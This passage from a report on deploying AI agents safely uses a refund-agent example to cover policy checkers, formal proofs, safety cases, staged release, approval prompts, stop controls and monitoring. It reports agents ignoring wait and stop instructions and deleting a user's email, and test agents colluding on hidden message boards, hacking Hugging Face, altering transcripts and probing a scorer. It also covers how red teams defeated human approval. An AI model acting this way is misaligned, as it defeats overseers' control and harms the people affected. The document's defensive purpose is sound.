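5. If it allows the payment, it adds $38 to the order's refund total and then sends the money. If it blocks the payment, it gives the agent the reason.

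Three of the shop's rules might look like this:

```
rule single_limit
  when   pay_refund(order, amount)
  if     amount > $200
  then   block

rule clerk_approval
  when   pay_refund(order, amount)
  if     amount > $50 and no clerk has approved this payment
  then   ask a clerk

rule never_more_than_paid
  when   pay_refund(order, amount)
  if     refunded_so_far(order) + amount > price_paid(order)
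  then   block
```

The last rule depends on earlier actions. The checker allows the first request for $38 but blocks an identical second request because the total would be $76.

A short proof covers any number of requests. Let P be the price paid and R the recorded refund total, which starts at zero. The checker allows a refund of amount a only if R + a ≤ P, so the new total is also at most P. A blocked refund leaves R unchanged. R therefore never exceeds P, whatever refunds the model requests and in whatever order.

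The proof assumes that every payment goes through the checker and that the checker handles one request at a time. If two requests arrive together, the checker might read a total of zero for both, and the shop would pay $38 twice.

The rule can also allow an overpayment despite the proof. Suppose the agent requests a refund of −$10. The checker records it, and R falls to −$10, but the payment company rejects the request. The agent then asks for $48. The checker allows it because −10 + 48 = 38, and no clerk sees it because it is under $50. The customer has received $48 for a $38 kettle, yet R never exceeded P. The proof covers the shop's records, not its bank account, and someone has to notice this before the shop can fix the rule by blocking any amount that isn't positive.

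Updating the total before paying also has a drawback. If the payment company never makes the payment, the record still shows a refund, and the customer has to wait for a clerk to correct it. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) makes the same choice. An attempt uses up the agent's allowance even if nobody knows whether it worked, which prevents a second payment when a confirmation is slow.

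### Rules that no monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider examined monitors that can only watch a program's steps and halt it. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up after a finite number of steps and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Never refund more than was paid" meets this condition, because the violation happens at a particular refund and the monitor can stop the agent just before it.

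A monitor that can only block actions or halt the agent can't enforce the rule "Every valid claim is eventually paid." However long a customer has waited, the agent might still pay tomorrow, so no finite record shows a violation. Halting the agent would only keep the claim unpaid. With a 48-hour deadline for replies, the monitor could detect a violation, but it still couldn't write the missing reply. The shop needs software that can act as well as block, for example by sending any unanswered claim to a clerk after 40 hours.

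"Refund only honest customers" can't be enforced for a different reason. A liar and an honest customer can send identical emails about identical orders, so under any fixed rule the shop has to refund both or refuse both. The shop can instead use a rule based on something it can observe, such as "pay only after the parcel company confirms the return". Code can enforce that rule, but honest customers have to wait longer, and a dishonest one could send back an empty box.

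Checking some rules also requires comparing runs. Suppose the shop wants the agent's decision not to depend on a customer's surname. One refusal can't show a violation, because the shop would need to know how the agent would have handled the same claim under another name. A tester can try both names before launch, but a monitor observes only the run that happens. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that guardrails for agents are monitors in Schneider's sense, and therefore can't enforce some rules about the purpose of an action.

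### Three systems from 2025

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and a response, much like the shop's rules above. In the paper's example, before an agent transfers money, the software asks the user to confirm unless the recipient is a verified family member. It can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider. Programmers write the checks in Python, and the paper doesn't prove anything about them.

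In one test, an agent given risky programming instructions tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Of the rest, 58 came from two categories in which the agent hadn't produced the flaw being tested. Leaving those out, the rules flagged about 91%. Roughly one in six of the flagged programs turned out to be harmless on review. In another test, the rules stopped a household robot from completing any hazardous task, but its success rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%. The checks took less than three milliseconds on average, in runs that averaged about 10 to 25 seconds.

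*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for which tools an agent can call and with what inputs, and blocks all other calls. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver, which is software that decides whether a logical formula can be true, compares each revision with the existing rules. A revision that allows nothing new takes effect immediately, and any other revision needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but not that the first set of rules was right.

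In tests by Shi and colleagues on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The software automatically approved every expansion in these tests, so the results measure how well the model wrote rules rather than the value of the proof. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so reviewing them took little work. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text could lead the model to loosen its own rules. The solver would detect the change, but someone would still have to refuse it.

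In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model also writes the policy, this time as a Python program, along with formal conditions for that program. A verifier then tries to prove {A} p {B}, which means that if A is true when program p starts, B will be true when it ends. For example, A might be that the price is positive, and B that the program approves only amounts up to that price. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

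The proof doesn't cover every step. While the agent works, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the values that the program checks. If the model misreads $380 as $38, the program will approve the wrong amount even though it is working correctly.

VeriGuard and a simpler defence, in which a language model judged each action, both stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench with all four models tested. VeriGuard's agents completed more tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4, they completed 85.1%, compared with 68.3% under the simpler defence and 99.8% with no attack and no defence. In a separate test, researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, and attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof. The proof may still prevent failures outside the benchmark, but these results don't show that it does.

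The response to a violation also affects both security and task success. Ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent finished nothing. Blocking only the suspicious tool call raised task success to 44.6%. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and letting it make a new plan raised it to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Doing both gave 63.3% task success with no successful attacks. The shop's checker should likewise block the payment and tell the agent why.

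### Rules that depend on history

The most ambitious work from 2026 proves more about rules that depend on earlier actions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that run computer commands whose effects can be hard to predict. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. If the observed effects comply with the policy, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

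In one example, Tether lets an agent upload a harmless report to an outside website. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and repeats the same upload command. Tether blocks this second upload because the report now carries the inventory's "sensitive" label, which follows the data through any number of intermediate copies.

Sistla and colleagues use Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. They prove, for example, that adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's refusal, and that a blocked action leaves the security labels unchanged. They don't prove that Tether identifies every effect of a command correctly, but they test this by carrying out the same data transfers in many different ways and comparing the results.

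Tether blocked every attack whose effects it could trace, but it also wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. This result excludes attacks that break no rule about data or permissions. It also excludes attacks that involve untraced interactions with outside systems, such as database queries, although a policy can block those interactions altogether. A refund would be a difficult case because the shop can't try out a payment in a disposable copy and can only hold the request or send it.

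Agenra focuses on allowances that an agent uses up, so it is closer to the shop's needs. It shows how a change that seems generous can cause trouble. Suppose the agent may refund a toaster once and a kettle once, and the software checks those permissions in that order. Someone then extends the toaster permission to cover either item. If the agent refunds the kettle first, it uses up the extended permission, and the toaster refund fails. The agent could also refund the kettle twice.

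Agenra therefore checks whether every sequence that worked before a change would still work after it. In a test of 51 changes, it certified all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A change that passes this check can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one refund to two preserves every old workflow but allows a double payment. Shivakumar and colleagues prove the properties of the core that checks each call, but assume that the tools do only what their descriptions state and that calls arrive one at a time.

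| System | Who writes the rules | What is proved | Main test result | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | People, or a model | Nothing | Flagged about 91% of risky programs | Safe robot tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Progent | A model, with optional rules from people | Permissions can't grow without approval | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | Little loss of task success reported |
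| VeriGuard | A model, with a person's answers to its questions | The policy program meets its formal conditions | No successful attacks on Agent Security Bench | Tasks completed fell from 99.8% to 85.1% with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Tether | People | Properties of the policy and how it combines rules | Blocked every attack it could trace | Blocked 2.3% to 5.0% of harmless runs |
| Agenra | People | Properties of the code that checks calls and spends allowances | Certified 21 of 21 harmless changes and 0 of 30 harmful ones | Failed attempts use up allowances |

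The systems were tested on different tasks and attacks, so their results aren't comparable. Only AgentSpec's delay is clearly negligible. Progent and VeriGuard both call a language model while the agent works, which usually takes far longer than checking a written rule. Tether has to trace each command, and its prototype does this with a portable tool that is expected to be replaced by a faster one for large-scale use.

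### When a model writes the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow. Tether's benchmark policy has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues call writing a realistic policy tedious and error-prone. The shop could ask a model to turn its refund policy into rules, but would then have to find the model's mistakes.

AgentSpec tested rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. The rules caught 87.26% of risky programs, but some protected only the files named in the examples and missed others just as important. When told to prevent dangerous pouring, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. For the household robot, the paper reports 95.56%, which it describes both as precision (the share of blocked actions that were really dangerous) and as the share of dangerous cases blocked. It also reports a recall of 70.96%, which normally means that 29% of dangerous cases got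 through, so the higher figure is probably precision.

A formal proof doesn't catch a misunderstanding that appears in both the program and its conditions. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, but the model writes both the program and the conditions to count from the date of purchase. The verifier will find that the program meets its conditions, and the agent will refuse some valid returns. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check that the conditions express what the user meant.

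The shop can make that check easier by asking the model for examples as well as rules. A clerk may not be able to read formal conditions but can easily judge whether the shop should take back a kettle bought 35 days ago and delivered 29 days ago. Someone at the shop should approve the final rules before they take effect, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more ambitious programme. It aims for quantitative guarantees about how even very capable AI systems affect the world, and bases each guarantee on three parts:

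- A specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

For the shop's payments, the specification could be that no customer receives more than they paid. The world model would describe how the payment company responds to requests, including slow and repeated ones. The verifier would check the payment code against both.

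One objection is that any specification will leave something out. The shop could prove every rule about money and still leave a dangerous heater in use, because none of the rules mentions heaters. In a smaller example from Shivakumar and colleagues, the policy for sending a report to a coworker required the text to be public but didn't require it to come from the report. The agent could therefore send her unrelated public text, even though the software enforced the policy correctly.

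The programme's supporters can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to cover everything people value. Ruling out a few serious, well-defined harms would be useful, and other safeguards could deal with the rest. This approach works well for overpayments but less well for "harm to customers", where the difficult part is deciding what counts as harm.

Another objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to get strong guarantees about most of the serious threats from AI. A refund system has a milder version of this problem, because a proof about it holds only if the payment company behaves as the proof describes.

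A world model can allow for uncertainty, though. Cautious assumptions make a guarantee more believable but prevent more legitimate work. For example, the shop could assume that the payment company may pay each request zero, one or two times. To guarantee that no more than $25,000 leaves the bank in a day, it would then have to stop at $12,500 of requests, which is less than the $16,000 it refunds on an ordinary day. If the payment company reliably rejects repeated reference numbers, the shop can accept the full $25,000 of requests, but the guarantee then depends on another company's software.

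The shop can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. If the bank statement shows three payments for one request, the model is wrong, and the scaffold should stop all refunds until someone investigates. This limits later losses but can't recover the first payment.

Proofs also take a lot of work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write world models and proofs, and a small, trusted program can check a proof whoever wrote it. This makes the proof less of an obstacle, but people still have to decide whether the specification and the world model are right. Tether and Agenra already have specifications and machine-checked proofs. Their proofs rely on assumptions about outside systems instead of a full world model, which makes their guarantees achievable now but limits them mostly to software.

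### Four designs for the refund agent

The shop can choose how much of the agent's freedom to give up for stronger guarantees. A fixed workflow can guarantee that every email will end in a payment, a refusal or a referral to a clerk, which a monitor can't do. Programmers can prove this by giving every step a time limit and following each path through the workflow. If the model chooses each step instead, the shop can still prove that the agent stays within certain limits, but not that it finishes the job sensibly.

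A shop that sells kettles doesn't need the same design for every claim, since only about 100 refunds a day fall outside the fixed workflow. The shop would gain little from unrestricted tool use.

| Design | What it can do | What the shop can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow: the model fills in a form, and code does the rest | Settle about 300 of the 400 daily refunds | Payments stay within the price and the caps, money goes only to the original card, and every email reaches one of three endings | That the form describes the email correctly, or that the customer is honest |
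| Menu of plans: the model picks one of ten workflows that programmers wrote | Also handle exchanges and claims for several orders, if a plan covers them | The same properties for each plan, and that hostile text can't add a step | That the model picks the right plan |
| Chosen tools with runtime rules: the model decides each step, and code checks it | Handle unusual requests that no plan covers | No sequence of calls breaks the written payment rules | That the agent finishes, chooses sensible steps or writes truthful replies |
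| Free tool use: the model also writes and runs code and uses the web | Take on tasks that nobody planned for | Only limits enforced outside the agent, such as the payment company's daily cap and the sandbox's list of permitted addresses | What its code will do within those limits, or what data it will send to permitted addresses |

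## Releasing in stages and keeping people in charge

The refund agent may have proven payment limits and good test results, but someone still has to decide whether it is ready for real customers. That person needs to see how the evidence supports the decision and what could still go wrong.

### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Feakins and colleagues criticise recent safety cases for advanced AI because most of them argue that a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engine makers also base their safety argument on the decisions they made throughout the design. Without that design history, a safety case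 can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a release without real scrutiny.

The shop's case should therefore cite design choices as well as test results. A short version might look like this:

| Part | The refund agent's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next three months, at its current stage of release, the agent will make no payment outside the written limits and will send a clerk at least 99% of emails about dangerous products |
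| Argument | Ordinary code enforces the payment limits whatever the model writes. A word filter and the reading model's "other" category send dangerous products to a clerk |
| Evidence | The proof about the payment rules, the tests of every limit, and 300 test emails about dangerous products that all reached a clerk |
| Assumptions | Every payment goes through the checker, the payment company rejects repeated reference numbers, the test emails resemble real ones, and nobody changes the model or its permissions |
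| Remaining risk | Customers may lie about damage, and the agent may miss a dangerous product |
| Person who accepts it | The shop's head of operations, who signs and dates the case |
| Defeated by | Any payment outside the limits, because it would show that the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong |

The claim covers only one stage and three months. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes constrained claims like this from direct assertions that a system is safe.

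The head of operations should know how large the remaining risk could be. If one email in 1,000 describes a dangerous product, the shop will receive about 90 such emails in three months. Even after 300 clean tests, the failure rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean an average of nearly one missed warning in that time. If that is too many, the shop can have a clerk read every claim about a heater.

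A safety case can also show that a system isn't ready. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted one for a fictional robot maker that wants a coding agent to write its product software. The claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They listed 18 defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and resolved only one. One of the unresolved defeaters was that nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000 figure. The decision therefore changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on its controls.

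Barrett and colleagues also want the decision-maker to write down what they understand, what they take on trust and why, and which gaps matter. The head of operations may not be able to check a proof, but should be able to explain what would happen if the payment company accepted the same reference number twice. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of this understanding but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

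A signature also makes it harder to blame the software later. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford uses that phrase for companies that say the algorithm was responsible.

### Four stages of release

The head of operations can approve the agent one stage at a time. The numbers below are examples, and the shop should set its own before the first stage.

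| Stage | What the agent does | Entry criteria | Rollback criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Processes copies of all incoming mail beside staff, with no payment credential and no way to send messages | It has passed the test plan, and a tester has tried and failed to make it pay or send anything | It misses a dangerous product or gets more than 5% of a week's claims wrong: back to testing |
| Drafts | Prepares refunds and replies, and a clerk approves each one | Two weeks in shadow with at least 97% of claims correct and no missed danger | It misses a dangerous product, or clerks correct more than 5% of a week's drafts: back to shadow |
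| Small refunds | Pays up to $20 alone, within $1,000 a day | Four weeks of drafts with at most 3% corrected, and clerks catch 90% of planted errors | A payment outside the limits, a missed danger, or more than 3% errors in a week's sample: back to drafts |
| Wider limits | Pays up to $50 alone, within the $25,000 daily cap | 1,500 small refunds with at most 1% wrong, and a successful test of the stop | The same events, or a day with more than $20,000 of refunds that nobody can explain: back to drafts |

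Planted errors are bad drafts that a supervisor puts in the queue to see whether clerks catch them. The scaffold must never pay these drafts, even if a clerk approves them.

Two weeks in shadow give the shop about 5,600 refund decisions to compare. Staff make mistakes too, so when they disagree with the agent, a second clerk should judge the claim without knowing which decision was the agent's. The agent doesn't pay or write to anyone during the shadow stage, so the shop can't learn how it handles slow payments or how customers respond to its messages.

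At the small-refund stage, the agent can lose at most $1,000 a day on refunds it pays without a clerk's help. If it pays fifty $20 refunds a day, it will have paid 1,500 in a month. If none of those is a mistake, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than 0.2%, but only for refunds of that size.

Any clerk should be able to move the agent back a stage, but only the head of operations should be able to move it forward. Some rollbacks can be automatic. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for Claude Code on several plans so that a separate model, called a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Large business customers initially had to opt in. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software returns to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

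### From a toy inbox to a real one

A wider release can also break a safeguard that worked at a smaller scale. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting, but it began deleting emails anyway. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

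Yue had used the same workflow on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, her much larger real inbox filled the context window, and the scaffold condensed the history and lost her instruction. This explanation is plausible, but Yue wasn't certain of the whole cause. She had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

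If the toy inbox never filled the context window, successful tests on it could not have revealed the fault. The shop's shadow stage should therefore use a full day's mail, including the longest threads. Yue's approval rule was only text in the context window, like Lemkin's instruction to Replit's coding agent.

### What people do with approval prompts

Syed and colleagues name approval fatigue and automation bias as the characteristic problems of agents that wait for a person's consent. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

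Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

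Adding the testers' approval to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught just six of the 116 that the classifier missed.

These figures come from a company promoting its own feature, and the testers weren't protecting their own work. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the harm and the two sets of sessions may have involved different work.

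Many users avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or set the software to stop prompting them about commands.

People seem more careful when a decision is worth their time. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, although some may just prefer another approach. Anthropic's earlier study found that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt more. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. A clerk may likewise be more useful for answering an unusual question than for approving a 300th kettle in one day.

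Microsoft's red team spent a year attacking deployed agents, and human approval was the control it defeated most consistently. The testers wore people down with approval requests, influenced whether the agent asked for approval at all, or reached a harmful result through steps that each looked minor. In several tests, the attack succeeded without anyone doing anything after starting the agent. Even allowing for the testers' skill, an approval button is weak protection by itself.

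### Where to spend a clerk's time

Checking all 400 daily refunds at 30 seconds each takes three hours and twenty minutes. The clerk would reach the fiftieth after 25 minutes. If the clerk tires as Anthropic's testers did, he or she would check most of the refunds when least attentive.

Checking only the 40 largest refunds takes 20 minutes. If these average $120, they total $4,800, or 30% of the day's $16,000 in refunds. But if 1% of refunds are wrong regardless of size, the clerk misses an average of 3.6 of the four daily errors.

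Checking a random sample of 20 from the other 360 takes ten more minutes. At a 1% error rate, the sample would include a wrong refund only about once every five days. But if a faulty update raised the rate to 10%, the sample would have an 88% chance of including one on the first day. This makes the sample more useful for noticing a change in the error rate than for catching individual mistakes.

### Making approval count

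Microsoft's recommendations respond to the weaknesses its testers exploited, though it doesn't report how much each one helps. One is to build the approval prompt from the tool call, because an agent can describe a harmful action in harmless words. Suppose the refund agent writes, "Goodwill refund, as agreed with the customer." The scaffold can instead use the call and the shop's records to write, "Pay $180 for order 5123. Delivered 41 days ago; return limit 30 days. No staff record of an agreement." The clerk then has a reason to refuse. If a request to "resolve the case" includes a payment, a reply and a note, the prompt should also list them as separate actions.

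Fixed code should decide when an agent needs a person's approval. Yue's agent was told to wait but went ahead anyway, and Microsoft's testers could influence agents that decided for themselves when to seek approval. The shop's payment checker already sends any refund above $50 to a clerk for review. It should also add up related payments, so that four $45 refunds to one customer in a day trigger a review even though each is below the limit.

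The amount of review should depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. If the scaffold holds refunds for an hour, a clerk can cancel them, so checking a sample of the small ones may be enough. Nobody can take back advice to keep using a dangerous heater, so a clerk should read that reply before it goes out. Requiring approval only in such cases also means fewer prompts, which matters if attention falls as sharply as it did in Anthropic's experiment. A sudden rise in approval requests should raise an alarm, because an attacker may be trying to tire the clerk.

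The shop can measure its clerks' attention with the planted errors. Two errors per working day come to 40 in four weeks, so the clerks must catch at least 36 to meet the 90% target. If they catch far fewer, the shop should shorten the queue or improve the prompts before it gives the agent more freedom. Telling clerks to concentrate harder is unlikely to be enough.

### A stop that works without the model

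When Yue saw her emails disappearing, she sent several messages from her phone telling the agent to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to her computer to end the program. According to PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox*, another user told her that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. Her screenshots show variations on it but never the word alone. The public account comes largely from her own posts.

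If the other user was right, OpenClaw had a stop command in ordinary code, but it was little use to someone who didn't know the exact word. Her other messages were text for the model to interpret. The agent later promised to save her instruction as a permanent rule. A saved rule can survive when the scaffold condenses the history, but the model may still not follow it.

Syed and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown from authorised people, and consider this hard to guarantee. They distinguish it from an agent that obeys anyone. A customer's email that says "stop all refunds" shouldn't halt the shop's agent, but a clerk's button should. Pressing it should do five things, none of which involves the model:

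1. The payment checker refuses all new refunds.
2. The scaffold cancels any refunds still in their one-hour hold.
3. The payment company revokes the agent's credential, in case a payment can bypass the checker.
4. The operating system ends the agent's processes.
5. The mail software sends new emails to the clerks.

The stop button should work from a phone, and any clerk should be able to press it without asking a manager. Only the head of operations should be able to restart the agent. A mistaken stop makes customers wait, which usually does much less harm than stopping too late.

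Many organisations may not have such a control. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) cites a report by Kiteworks, a vendor, in which 60% of organisations didn't know how to stop an erring agent quickly. A vendor's survey is weak evidence, but the shop can easily test its own control. Before each wider stage, someone should press the button on a test copy while refunds are in progress, confirm that the next payment fails, and record how long everything took.

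The test should include a night when the usual manager is away. If a fraudster takes over payments at midnight and nobody can stop the agent until 8 a.m., the hourly cap of $2,500 still allows $20,000 in refunds. The one-hour hold would let the shop cancel only the last $2,500.

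## Monitoring, responding to incidents and retiring the agent

A stop button limits damage only if someone knows when to press it. Once the refund agent is live, the shop depends on its records to detect failures and on people to respond.

### What to record

A useful log lets an investigator reconstruct a case without asking the agent about it. For the cracked kettle, the log might contain these entries:

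| Record | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Email 88 from the customer's verified address, and order record 5107 from the database | What did the model read, and who wrote it? |
| Tool calls and results | Refund of $38 requested at 10:02:11 and confirmed at 10:02:14 | What did the agent do? |
| Memory reads and writes | No notes read, and one saved: "kettle, damaged, refunded" | Could a false note have affected the decision? |
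| Approvals | None, because the refund was below $50 | Who or what allowed the payment? |
| Versions | Model, instructions, refund policy, payment rules and tool descriptions | What has changed since the last correct case? |

The scaffold and the payment checker should write these entries, and the agent should be unable to change them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found such alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless OpenAI and METR are describing different records.

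A complete log is also a second copy of everything customers have written, including the hospital stay. The shop can reduce the privacy risk by logging each email's identifier instead of its text, and by letting only investigators open the log. Deleting logs early protects customers but can erase evidence of old failures. OpenAI took almost two months to find one intrusion by its agents, and a company that kept logs for only 30 days would have deleted the records of it by then.

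### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text can leave out what matters most, as it often did when models cheated in AISI's tests.

OpenAI's agents were much more open in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent described its attack on another company as "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another reasoned that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" on a shared message board. Someone who read only the first part of the second agent's reasoning might have concluded that it had refused.

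OpenAI uses language models to monitor other models' reasoning and actions. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after the incident, knowing what had happened. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. The shop should investigate when an agent's reasoning looks suspicious, but innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Some developers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

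### Alerts and false alarms

Some failures are visible in a single action, such as a request for a $250 refund. Others appear only over a session, as when the agent keeps looking up orders for one email, even though each search is permitted. The hardest to notice appear only across many sessions or agents, as when several customers send the same photograph of a broken kettle.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several of Hugging Face's security systems raised signals during the July attack, but that nobody gave them enough priority or combined them in time. Combining the signals eventually exposed the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

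More sensitive alerts are not always the answer, because most alerts about rare failures are false. Suppose one case in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The chance that a flagged case is really bad is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

At 1,000 emails a day, the shop would get about eleven alerts, ten of them false. A clerk could check eleven held cases in 22 minutes, at two minutes each. But if every alert stopped the agent, false alarms would stop it about ten times a day. The shop should reserve automatic stops for events that are almost certainly faults, such as a payment on the bank statement that exceeds the limit.

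Reducing the false-flag rate to 0.1% would make 47% of alerts correct. Alternatively, the shop could add a second detector with the original error rates and act only when both flag a case. If the detectors make independent mistakes, 89% of these joint alerts would be correct, but the pair would catch only 81% of bad cases.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to persist at long tasks, and switched off safeguards it uses for customers. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have been impossible.

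Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the required answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them too. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

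The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to hacking exercises (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). It recovered records of about 17,600 actions. Most of them failed, but the agents could keep trying (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

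#### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance was not clear to the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
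| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the package store, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, revoked credentials and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a reason to look for other weaknesses. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

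#### Detection and containment

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July because agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. The agents continued after the alarm and, according to OpenAI's timeline, read 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and created an administrator account at 16:48. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which helped connect the two cases. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement that day and announced it on 21 July.

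In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym, cut off the research environment's outgoing network access and later removed the package store from that environment.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but these refused much of the work because the records contained real attack commands. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own computers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material.

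#### What OpenAI changed

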